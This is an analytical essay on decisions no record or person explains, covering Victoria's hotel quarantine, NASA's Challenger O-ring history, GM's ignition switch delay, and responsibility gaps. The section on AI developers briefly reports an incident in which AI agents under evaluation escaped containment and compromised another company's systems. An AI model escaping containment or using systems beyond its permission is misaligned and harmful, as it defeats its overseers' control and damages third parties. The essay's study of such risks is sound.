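# Organizational Decisions That No Document or Individual Can Explain

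## What would it mean for a decision to have no explanation on record?

Organizations make decisions through meetings, forms, telephone calls and habit, and they record only some of this. When a decision leads to deaths or other serious harm, a government or the organization itself usually appoints investigators to find out who decided and why. Sometimes they cannot learn this from any person or document. Three heavily investigated American cases raise this problem: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, General Motors' long delay in recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. The problem can be called distributed opacity, a condition in which no single record, person or part of an organization contains the explanation of what the whole did.

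Decisions that no one can explain often leave plenty of evidence behind. General Motors hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate its ignition switch, and his team collected more than 41 million documents and interviewed more than 230 witnesses, according to his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014). Yet his report called the identity of any actual decision-maker "impenetrable", as quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014).

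The Australian state of Victoria provides an even starker example. In March 2020 its government began confining returning travellers to hotels for 14 days to keep COVID-19 out of the community, with private security guards at the doors. In May and June the virus escaped from two of the hotels through people who worked there. Genomic evidence tied 99 per cent of the state's second wave to those escapes, and hundreds of people died. The COVID-19 Hotel Quarantine Inquiry's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2020), by the retired judge Jennifer Coate, draws on 96 witnesses and more than 350,000 pages of documents. One of Coate's questions was who had chosen private guards over police. None of the documents showed a "contemporaneous rationale" for the choice, The New Daily (2020) reported, and according to the NZ Herald the witnesses "all vigorously disputed" having played a part in it.

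Coate did find that the police chief had said he would prefer guards to do the job, with police as back-up. Someone passed this on to a planning meeting that afternoon, where nobody discussed it much or objected, according to InDaily Queensland's *Scathing report into hotel quarantine debacle may fuel class actions* (2020). Some officials told the inquiry that there had been no decision, only "assumptions" that crept in. A commentator in The Conversation found this hard to believe but conceded that nothing in Coate's report contradicted it.

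### Record, testimony and reconstruction

A record is something made at the time of the events, such as a memo, an e-mail, the minutes of a meeting or a phone log. Testimony is what people say about the events afterwards, usually in response to questions. A reconstruction is an explanation that someone later pieces together from many records, testimonies or measurements, none of which states that explanation.

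A telephone call on the first day of the Victorian program involves all three. Just before 12.20 pm on 27 March 2020, Chris Eccles, the head of the Premier's department, stepped out of a meeting to ring Simon Phemister, the head of the state's jobs department. The inquiry's chapter on those days, *The day was measured in minutes* (2020), gives the record of the call, which lasted six minutes and one second. It also gives two conflicting testimonies. Eccles said he rang about hotel rooms and logistics and was not handing over the whole program. Phemister came away believing that his department now ran it "from end-to-end".

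The log is exact, but it omits the point that matters. Coate relied on what happened next, without having to decide which man remembered better. Phemister had set to work at once as the person in charge, so she found that the call had in effect commissioned his department, whatever Eccles intended. She also found that the call had in effect settled on hotels as the place of detention. The Premier thought that question was still open the next day, but she saw no evidence that anyone considered another option after the two men spoke. Neither finding appears in the log, and neither man's account contains both.

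Reconstructions of this kind can only be as good as the evidence collected for them. After its public hearings ended, the COVID-19 Hotel Quarantine Inquiry learned of potentially significant material that nobody had handed over, and it delayed its report by more than six weeks to gather it. Reconstructions also depend on cross-checking, because one that merely repeats the most confident witness adds nothing to that person's testimony. Valukas told the Senate that his team had tested what employees said against the documents and other witnesses.

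### Four situations that look alike

An investigator who finds no explanation in the files may be facing any of these:

- Someone wrote the explanation down and hid it.
- Someone knew it and never wrote it down.
- Several people knew pieces of it and never combined them.
- Nobody held it at all.

Distributed opacity covers only the scattered explanation and the one that nobody held. The others are serious, but they have familiar remedies. A hidden paper calls for a subpoena or a forensic copy of a hard drive. Knowledge that stayed in someone's head calls for an interview, preferably before the person forgets or dies. (At General Motors some employees reported taking no notes at critical safety meetings, according to the Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*, which links the company's secrecy about internal discussions to legal worries.)

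Neither remedy works when knowledge is scattered. Even if every witness answers every question honestly and completely, the explanation will still not emerge, because each witness knows only a part of it and may not realize that it is part of anything. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour, hierarchy and reporting rules keep information from people.

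If nobody held the explanation for a decision, the decision still had causes, but it may have had no reason, in the sense of a consideration that somebody weighed. Coate could list several causes for the use of guards in Victoria, but there may have been no reason for it, because nobody compared guards with police and chose between them. If so, an investigator who keeps asking for the reason is looking for something that never existed.

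These cases all look the same from outside. The investigator finds no document, and the witness says "I don't know why we did that", as would either a liar or an honest person who knew only a fragment of the explanation. The same findings can therefore support opposite readings. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up at General Motors. Twelve days after his report came out, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wrote in an open letter to Valukas (2014) that the report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges and omitted material showing that top managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. If the group was right, some of the knowledge that seemed scattered was held at the top. A finding that nobody knew is very convenient for an organization facing lawsuits, which is a good reason to require more evidence for it than missing documents.

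### The problem of many hands

Even if the investigators establish who did what, they may still have nobody to hold responsible. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is difficult to assign moral responsibility for it to any of them.

A hypothetical hospital has stocked only one strength of a drug for years. The purchasing department finds a cheaper supplier, whose vials are twice as strong, and makes sure that the labels give the strength. The IT department shortens drug names on the ward screens to fit a new tablet, which happens to cut off the strength. Nursing management ends the rule that a second nurse must check this drug, because five years of checks have turned up no errors. The training department replaces its lesson on drug strengths, which has long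 been irrelevant, with one on infection control. Each department files a memo giving a decent reason for its change. A month later, a nurse draws the usual volume from a new vial, and the patient gets a double dose.

Nobody in this hospital decided to double the dose. One could blame the director, who is at the top, or the hospital as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He later pointed out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a leader who ritually "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and that the search for other responsible people often stops there. Blaming only the organization makes all its members equally guilty or equally excused, regardless of what each of them did.

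Thompson preferred to focus on individuals, asking whether each person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome and whether the person acted under compulsion or in ignorance. He argued that this works better than people expect if the outcome is described narrowly. In the hospital, there is no good answer to who caused the overdose, but there is one to who removed characters from a drug name without finding out what they meant. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because some kinds of mistake are so common in organizations that a competent manager ought to expect them. But Thompson admitted that even after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, the harm can be larger than all the shares together.

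Some philosophers go further than Thompson. Philip Pettit has described cases in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is, a "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009) reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that such conclusions are premature, and they mainly blame the method used to reach them.

A toy example shows how much the method matters. Two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only because both do. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), which borrows the example from Halpern, counts both factories as responsible and calls the result diffusion, since each can blame the other. The hospital case is similar, because the overdose needed all four steps and any one department could have prevented it by not taking its step. If there are instead three factories, all polluting, and the waste of any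 two is enough to kill the fish, no factory could have saved them by holding back. If responsibility requires having been able to prevent the harm, nobody is responsible, and there is a responsibility gap. But if two of the three factories had the same owner, that owner could have prevented it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) argues that merging control in this way can often close such a gap, though it also gives an arrangement of factories in which a merger does not. Whether "no one was responsible" is true may therefore depend on how an organization divides up its work, even when the physical events are the same.

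### A missing author and a missing explanation

Knowing who made a decision is different from knowing how it came about. The hospital's four memos, read together, completely explain the overdose, even though no one chose it. At General Motors, a single engineer approved a switch that fell far below the company's own specification. But at a House hearing, published as *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), Representative Diana DeGette complained that the Valukas report did not fully explain how the approval had come about.

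Thompson would probably resist too sharp a separation here. He criticized the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for sentences such as "information was not shared", because readers who want to prevent the same failure cannot tell from them whose job needs to change. Even when no one person made the whole decision, an explanation can still name the people who took each step, and it should if it is to be of practical use.

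Readers can just as easily confuse a decision that no single document explains with one that all the documents together fail to explain. No single memo explains the overdose, but the four together do. If the head of training had instead dropped the lesson after a chat in a corridor and had since died, the explanation would be missing from the whole archive, and more reading would not supply it. At the House hearing, Representative Michael Burgess put the General Motors case firmly among those where the material suffices, saying that the evidence was overwhelming and that what remained was "an analysis problem". The Victorian case is harder to place, because Coate's material, taken together, explains how guards came to be at the hotel doors but gives no rationale for preferring them to police.

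### Parameters and activations

Computer systems are also the work of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that different groups of engineers write different parts of a program, often on top of other companies' software, so it may be hard to find the faulty part or the people answerable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her point to machine learning. With a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, the program itself is also opaque.

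Such a network turns its input, for instance a sentence, into a list of numbers and transforms that list repeatedly. At each step it multiplies the numbers by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule and passes on the new list. The multipliers are the network's parameters. Training sets them through small adjustments over many examples, and afterwards they determine how the network responds to any input. The intermediate results are its activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with roughly 9 to 12 billion parameters each. A parameter of 0.017 has no meaning alone, because its effect depends on the activation it multiplies and on what later steps do with the product. The same parameter also helps to process many unrelated inputs, and any one output draws on a huge number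 of parameters. So nobody can tell from a single number what the network will do, just as no single memo stated that the hospital would double a dose. Anyone who has the network's files can read every parameter and log every activation, but would still need a reconstruction to explain an output.

### Three questions for each case

A decision has no explanation on record if nobody wrote one down at the time. Later explanations don't count, because an organization under investigation can come up with convincing reasons afterwards. It also matters whether the explanation was written in one place or split across several.

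Whether anyone intended a decision can depend on whether the question is about the individual steps or their result. All four hospital departments intended their own step, but none intended the overdose. The Victorian police chief expressed a preference for guards, but that did not amount to intending to put them in charge of infection control.

A missing record leaves open whether anyone could have explained the decision at the time. Suppose a visitor had arrived the day before the harm and asked people why things stood as they did. If one of them could have answered fully, the knowledge existed but was not written down. If none could, it still matters whether the visitor could have worked out the answer by talking to all of them. In the hospital, no employee could have explained why a double dose was about to happen, but a visitor with access to four memos could have worked it out in an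 afternoon.

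## How did NASA come to accept a failing seal?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. For more than eight years before the accident, engineers had written memos about the part that failed, and some of them had predicted a catastrophe. If written records can explain any harmful decision, they should explain why NASA kept flying with that part.

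Most of the evidence comes from the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. The report reprints memos, charts and long stretches of testimony, and readers have drawn very different conclusions from them.

### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, built their motors for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Workers at the launch site stacked each motor from four steel segments, which left three "field joints" where hot gas might escape. At each joint, a tongue on the upper segment fitted into a groove on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster in the gap between the tongue and the groove.

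The designers relied on putty inside the joint to keep the flame off the rubber. According to the Presidential Commission, they expected the gas pressure at ignition to drive the putty forward like a piston, compressing the air ahead of it and pushing the first ("primary") ring into the gap. If that ring failed, the secondary ring would seal the joint.

The primary ring had to move within a fraction of a second because the pressure that moved it also bent the metal. Thiokol had calculated that the bending would close the gap. In 1977 its engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the gap opened instead, by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol did not expect this to cause much trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought the design unacceptable and drafted two memos objecting to it, which his branch chief signed in January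 1978 and January 1979. The second reported that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

### The first damage and a new label

After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected gas to touch the rings, and nobody ever found deeper erosion on a primary ring in a field joint from a recovered booster. Yet managers left the erosion out of the headquarters review before the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

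In December 1982 Marshall changed the joint's official rating from "Criticality 1R" to "Criticality 1". The old rating meant that the joint's failure could kill the crew but that it had a backup. After further tests, Marshall's management had accepted that the secondary ring could not be relied on once the joint had bent. NASA's rules required a part like this to be able to survive one failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. He told the Commission that people in the program had considered the boosters among their smallest worries.

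The new rating did little to change what people believed. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the shuttle program, testified that he still expected both seals to work unless the parts fit together badly. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who had written the justification for flying with one seal, told investigators that he "thought it was already 1R". Some paperwork at Thiokol and Marshall carried the old rating long afterwards. A historian who found only the 1982 list would conclude that NASA knew it had a single seal, but few of the managers believed this.

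### Five steps from damage to launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident because it looked like a case of managers breaking rules. As she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind after reading the Commission's source documents in the National Archives. She found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had consistently followed it. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for how a group comes to accept departures from its own standards.

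Vaughan saw the same five steps recur over the years: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. The Commission's record of early 1984 shows one complete round:

1. Flight 41-B took off on 3 February. Inspectors later found erosion on the primary rings of two joints, one of them a field joint.
2. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a tracking record.
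3. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches had still held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch.
4. Marshall concluded in March that the damage was no reason to hold up future launches. On 30 March headquarters agreed to fly again, accepting that some erosion might occur.
5. Flight 41-C took off on 6 April.

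The boosters came back with more erosion in one joint and signs of heat in another. NASA could then repeat the cycle, this time with a precedent for accepting the damage.

The third step involved disagreement. Keith Coates of Marshall complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, pointed out that the older Titan rocket had flown more than a thousand similar joints without a failure, and he thought the shuttle's were more likely to fail. Headquarters ordered a formal review of the seals. The shuttle kept flying with a margin of five thousandths of an inch while the review was pending, and the final response came only in August 1985.

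NASA was also making the damage more frequent. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. Putty could hide a bad ring during this test, so Thiokol and NASA raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition jets of hot gas shot through the holes onto the rings. Inspectors had found damage in only one field joint on the first nine flights, but after the change they found it on more than half of the missions. Both organizations understood the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be certain that the joint passed its leak test. Being able to explain each new case probably made the erosion less frightening.

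### Cold, soot and a waived constraint

Flight 51-C took off on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. In four joints, gas blew past the primary ring or eroded it, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who examined the hardware, described the grease between the rings as black like coal. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. In effect, it rated the condition as undesirable but acceptable.

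This assessment then had to go up through NASA's management levels. Contractors reported to project managers at Marshall (Level III), who reported to the program office in Houston (Level II), which reported to headquarters (Level I). Thiokol's analysis filled 18 pages at one of the Marshall reviews. The version that reached Level I, on 21 February, was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

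Worse damage followed on flight 51-B in April. When Thiokol took apart one of the flight's nozzle joints in June, it found a primary ring that had never sealed. Gas had eroded the ring by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had eroded the secondary ring as well. (This was a different type of joint from the one that later destroyed Challenger.) Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a "launch constraint", which formally required NASA to deal with the problem before flying. He then waived it for each of the next six flights.

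Mulloy argued that the calculated maximum applied only to rings that sealed. He believed that a weak leak test had let a defective ring through and that a stronger test would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, replied that if the analysis had failed for one joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other.

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and people could die. In August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the full history of erosion. They recommended faster work on a solution and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol set up a task force, but it struggled to get help from the rest of the company. In October a manager, Robert Ebeling, opened a report on the task force with the word "HELP!".

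In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in the tracking system, although no one had solved it. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the accident. Mulloy testified that this entry was an error. Because of the entry, Challenger's last flight went through its reviews with no record of a constraint or a waiver.

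### Vaughan's three causes

Vaughan later summarized her explanation in a chapter of *NASA Cultures*. The first part is the culture that the engineers and managers working on the boosters created among themselves. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so an anomaly was not alarming in itself. Flights without damage often followed flights with it, which suggested that the last repair had worked. Some damage came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. Erosion eventually became so common that it looked normal. Once the group had accepted the first case, it judged later ones against that case rather than the original design.

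Vaughan calls the second cause the culture of production. Congress and the White House gave NASA less money than its plans required, and the agency came to value efficiency, schedules and procedure alongside good engineering. It stopped flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. People who had followed every procedure also felt they had done everything possible for safety.

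Her third cause is structural secrecy, in which the way an organization is set up can keep information from people without anyone hiding it. The reduction of 18 pages to one chart is an example. Senior officials depended on the project groups for engineering information, so they received the conclusion that erosion was acceptable without most of the reasons for doubting it. The safety staff depended on the same groups and could not run their own tests.

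### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. That evening they held a telephone conference with NASA that included 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the call mainly from testimony.

Boisjoly and his colleagues went through the history of damage and explained why cold worried them. Boisjoly said a cold ring would move into the gap more slowly, and he later compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol had tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between two plates and then moving the plates apart, as the metal moves in the joint. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. Robert Lund,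 the vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were 53°F or warmer, because Thiokol had no flight experience below that.

NASA's managers attacked Thiokol's reasoning. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger when pressed. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and later accepted that he may have asked whether NASA would have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer privately.

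The five-minute break lasted thirty minutes. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch, Boisjoly with photographs of the blackened grease and Arnold Thompson with a sketch of the joint. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. When the call resumed, Thiokol said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and it recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke.

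Lund later tried to explain his change of mind. He said Thiokol had always had to show that its motor was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He realized only days later that the roles had switched. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, observed that the engineers could not have proved that the motor wasn't ready. Five of the six field joints held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

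### The flights left out of the comparison

Better use of data NASA already had would have helped the engineers. That night the managers compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged field joints, which were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These show no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights, all of which had launched at 66°F or above. With those included, all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. Another of the twenty could not be inspected because its boosters were lost at sea.

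Inspectors had results for 23 flights and found damage on seven, including all four cold ones. If temperature did not matter, the chance of this would be about 1 in 250, because only 969 of the 245,157 ways to choose seven flights from 23 include all four cold ones. This rough calculation overstates the case somewhat, because the dividing line between warm and cold was drawn after looking at the results.

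The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, avoided the dividing line by using logistic regression. They modelled the probability of damage, p, at temperature t as log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt, using the values of a and b that best fit the data. If b is negative, damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They fitted one version to the number of damaged joints on each flight and another to whether a flight had any damage. Both gave strong evidence of a temperature effect. At 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, they estimated at least a 13 per cent probability of catastrophic failure. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

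At 31°F, the launch would be 22 degrees colder than any before it, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. It is still far more useful than the answer Boisjoly could give. It also fits Feynman's point, since a launch with a 13 per cent chance of disaster will usually succeed. A teaching text from the University of Waterloo uses the episode to warn students against judging a trend from part of the data.

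### What nobody wrote down

Boisjoly's July memo described the problem, and it is the best evidence against treating Challenger as an unexplained decision. He wrote that Thiokol's "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure while engineers worked on the seal. That sentence comes close to stating the thesis of Vaughan's book, published eleven years later.

However, neither the memo nor any other document the Commission reproduced explains how the mistaken position came to be accepted. NASA began with a design in which gas never touched the rings, and by 1985 it was flying with damage it considered normal. Nobody issued a paper changing the standard. At each review, NASA accepted a certain amount of damage for the next flight, relying on the reviews before it. At a hearing, Commission member Robert Hotz pieced this history together and asked Mulloy whether the criteria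 for flying had risen along with the damage. Mulloy agreed that they had, at least where a primary ring had failed to seal.

The worry about cold was also scattered. It appeared in Thiokol's charts in February 1985 and, with the test results, in a letter to Marshall that August. But NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and nobody had plotted all the flights by temperature. The passages the Commission quotes from Boisjoly's memo are about how fast the joint opens and don't mention temperature. There were written warnings that the seal might kill a crew, and separate written evidence that cold made the problem worse, but no document combined them into a temperature limit.

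This makes Challenger mostly a case in which the explanation was scattered but investigators could recover it. The half hour in Utah is an exception, because Thiokol had muted the line and the accounts of those present differ. Boisjoly felt that NASA had put the managers under great pressure. Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him and that tests had reassured him, since rings still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of them. Reading the archive will not settle which of these considerations moved the four managers, and they may not have known themselves.

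### Vaughan and the Commission

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself, at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticized Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems inside the center. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

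Vaughan credits the Commission with looking beyond the broken part, but she thinks it mostly blamed individuals. It called senior officials' ignorance a communication failure, when in her view the organization's structure had produced it. It also criticized NASA for its schedule without examining the politicians who set its budget. She told Columbia Magazine that the Commission had also misunderstood the language of the managers it questioned, and the hearings lend this some support. When Mulloy explained that a launch constraint had to be "addressed", Rogers asked whether he meant that they had to think about it. Mulloy meant that they had to present data showing that the earlier reasons for flying still held. He saw the six waivers as completed reviews, though they look like violations to an outsider.

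Hardy's conduct also fits Vaughan's account, because a manager determined to launch whatever the risk would hardly have said that he would not overrule the contractor. *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports another of the managers' complaints. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, found it strange that Thiokol had been ready to launch on the morning of 27 January, when he believed the temperature was about 40°F. If Thiokol was ready to launch at that temperature, the 53°F limit was new that evening.

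But Vaughan's claim that NASA followed its own procedures goes too far. NASA required its projects to report launch constraints to Level II, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Structural secrecy also explains some of the evidence less well. At about 11.30 pm on the night of the conference, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the head of the program at Level II. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the two-hour argument they had just had over the seals. Mulloy defended this by saying that the matter had been resolved at his level and broke no launch rule. He may have believed this. Still, the organization had put the right people on the same call, and Aldrich did not learn of the argument because Mulloy and Reinartz chose not to tell him.

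Which reading is right affects both who is to blame and how to prevent a repeat. New managers and stricter reporting rules should help if the problem was that a few managers failed to speak up. But if the budget, the schedule and the reporting structure had made silence seem reasonable, new managers would probably repeat the mistake. Whether such cases are honest mistakes or calculated wrongdoing is a wider dispute.

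### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA began recording all anomalies to track trends, brought astronauts into management, and let engineers take part in every stage of the pre-launch reviews. In January 2003, during the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam fell from the external fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up on its return, and another seven people died.

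In *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan describes parallels between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The shuttle's design did not permit foam strikes, but foam had been hitting the shuttle since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had come to treat the damage as routine maintenance. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the wing. Managers refused, partly because the engineers had not used the proper channels. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove that something was unsafe.

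The Columbia investigators' agreement with Vaughan adds little to her own judgment, because they did not test her theory independently. She worked on their staff and largely wrote the chapter of their report that compares the two accidents. The second accident itself does fit her theory, which she had published seven years earlier. She had also argued that the causes lay in parts of the organization that NASA's reforms had not reached, and if that were true, one would expect another accident.

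Engineers left a trail of worried memos about the O-rings, but for the foam, Vaughan found "no such paper trail, no worried engineers" in the years before the accident. NASA had expected to replace damaged tiles since the design stage, so people never started out alarmed by such damage and gradually came to accept it. Vaughan says that in this case normalization began before the first launch. That may be so, but she is then using the theory to explain both why warnings were overruled and why there were none, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it.

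Both cases were also chosen because they ended in disaster. The shuttle had anomalies on every flight, and NASA accepted many that never hurt anyone. To show that normalization predicts accidents, a researcher would need to compare the anomalies NASA accepted with those it stopped to repair, without knowing beforehand which ones proved fatal. The two shuttle histories show convincingly how a group can lower its standards without deciding to, but they give much less idea of how often this ends badly.

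### Can anyone recognize it beforehand?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the concept to companies that have not had a disaster. They argue that four mechanisms are present at the leading AI developers: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the weakening of independent oversight. The companies compete to release models first, and they treat each release without a catastrophe as evidence that their tests work. Their safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases. The companies also write and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them.

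Much of this is plausible, but it describes conditions in which standards might slip and does not show that they have. The paper cites OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and compromised another company's systems. In Vaughan's sequence, that is a signal of danger. Showing normalization would require evidence that the company reviewed the incident, accepted the risk and carried on with a looser standard than before. Departures are also harder to measure in AI. NASA had a design under which the rings should never erode, so anyone could measure the departure from it. AI developers have few settled standards to depart from, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that in a young industry common practice becomes the standard.

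They acknowledge that their evidence is weak. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have repeatedly revised their policies, which they write is consistent with normalization but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. A company may relax a rule, for example, because it discovered that the rule was pointless.

To tell the two apart, they propose collecting every published version of the companies' safety policies, coding each change as stricter or looser, and comparing the dates with those of other events. Changes should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalizing risk. Nobody has yet done this study, and the results might be hard to interpret because a rival's release often brings new safety information. But researchers could do it before an accident, whereas the archive Vaughan used was opened only because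 of one.

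## Why did General Motors take a decade to recall a switch?

NASA's engineers warned for years that their seal could kill a crew, but most of the people at General Motors who dealt with the faulty ignition switch thought of it as a nuisance. Drivers of the new Chevrolet Cobalt began complaining in 2004 that the car could shut off on the road, and GM did not recall it until February 2014. In those ten years, engineers, committees, lawyers and safety investigators all considered the problem, some several times.

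### A key that turned too easily

The ignition key in a Cobalt has a Run position, in which the engine works, and an Accessory position, which powers only things like the radio. A spring and plunger inside the switch hold the key where the driver leaves it, and the turning force needed to move it is called torque. GM specified a torque of 20 newton-centimetres between Run and Accessory, plus or minus 5. In February 2002 an engineer at Delphi, the supplier, reported a torque as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014).

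A bunch of keys hanging two centimetres to the side of the key's axis would overcome that resistance if it weighed a little under half a kilogram. At GM's lower limit of 15, it would have to weigh about three quarters of a kilogram. Few people carry keys that heavy, but a pothole can make a lighter bunch pull just as hard, and a driver's knee can easily push harder.

When the key slips to Accessory, the engine stops while the car is still moving, and the driver loses power steering and power brakes. The airbags also do not deploy, because a computer in the car disables them when the switch is in Accessory. This makes the fault especially dangerous when a car runs off the road, because the jolts can turn the key just before the car hits a tree.

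### A matter of convenience

GM staff encountered the fault early. Joseph Taylor, who managed quality for the Cobalt program, was driving one of the cars when it stalled. According to Electronic Design, he and others regarded such stalls as an inconvenience to the customer. GM had recently made a similar argument to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. In a May 2004 demonstration, on a matter unrelated to the Cobalt, it tried to show officials that a stall in a moving car was not a safety problem, even without power steering and power brakes. The officials would not promise to spare manufacturers from recalls over stalling.

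That argument left out the airbags. Valukas told the Senate that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail when the ignition switch was in the Accessory position.

GM had a committee that should have caught this. The Vehicle and Process Integration Review brought together engineers from across the vehicle so that they would notice when a problem in one system affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). In February 2005 GM notified its dealers, but not its customers, that the switch's low torque could let a driver turn off the engine by accident. On 1 March the committee received a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. The engineers' ideas that month included replacing the slot in the key's head with a hole, so that the key ring would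 pull with less leverage.

GM did not adopt these ideas at the time. According to an opening statement at an April 2014 U.S. House hearing, the company had decided that tooling and parts would cost too much and that no solution was "an acceptable business case". A company timeline published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) shows that GM opened another investigation into the stalls in June 2005 and closed it five days later. In November it sent dealers a bulletin about lighter key chains and an insert for the key's slot. It did not change the key itself until August 2009. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that a product safety team at some point tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

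GM employees repeated two rules to Valukas's team, that cost is irrelevant when safety is at issue and that cost is everything. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) quotes his report at length on how these rules conflicted. Which rule applied depended on how engineers classified a problem, since they were supposed to consider cost when fixing an inconvenience but not when fixing a safety defect. Valukas wrote that after the engineers had wrongly classified the stalls as an inconvenience, "cost considerations that would otherwise have been immaterial became part of their calculus".

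In a company statement posted by the Center for Auto Safety, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, stressed that Valukas's inquiry had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost. That may be literally true, but people who believe they are discussing convenience cannot knowingly make such a trade. The important choice had already been made by the time the committees discussed prices, and it had not looked like a choice about safety.

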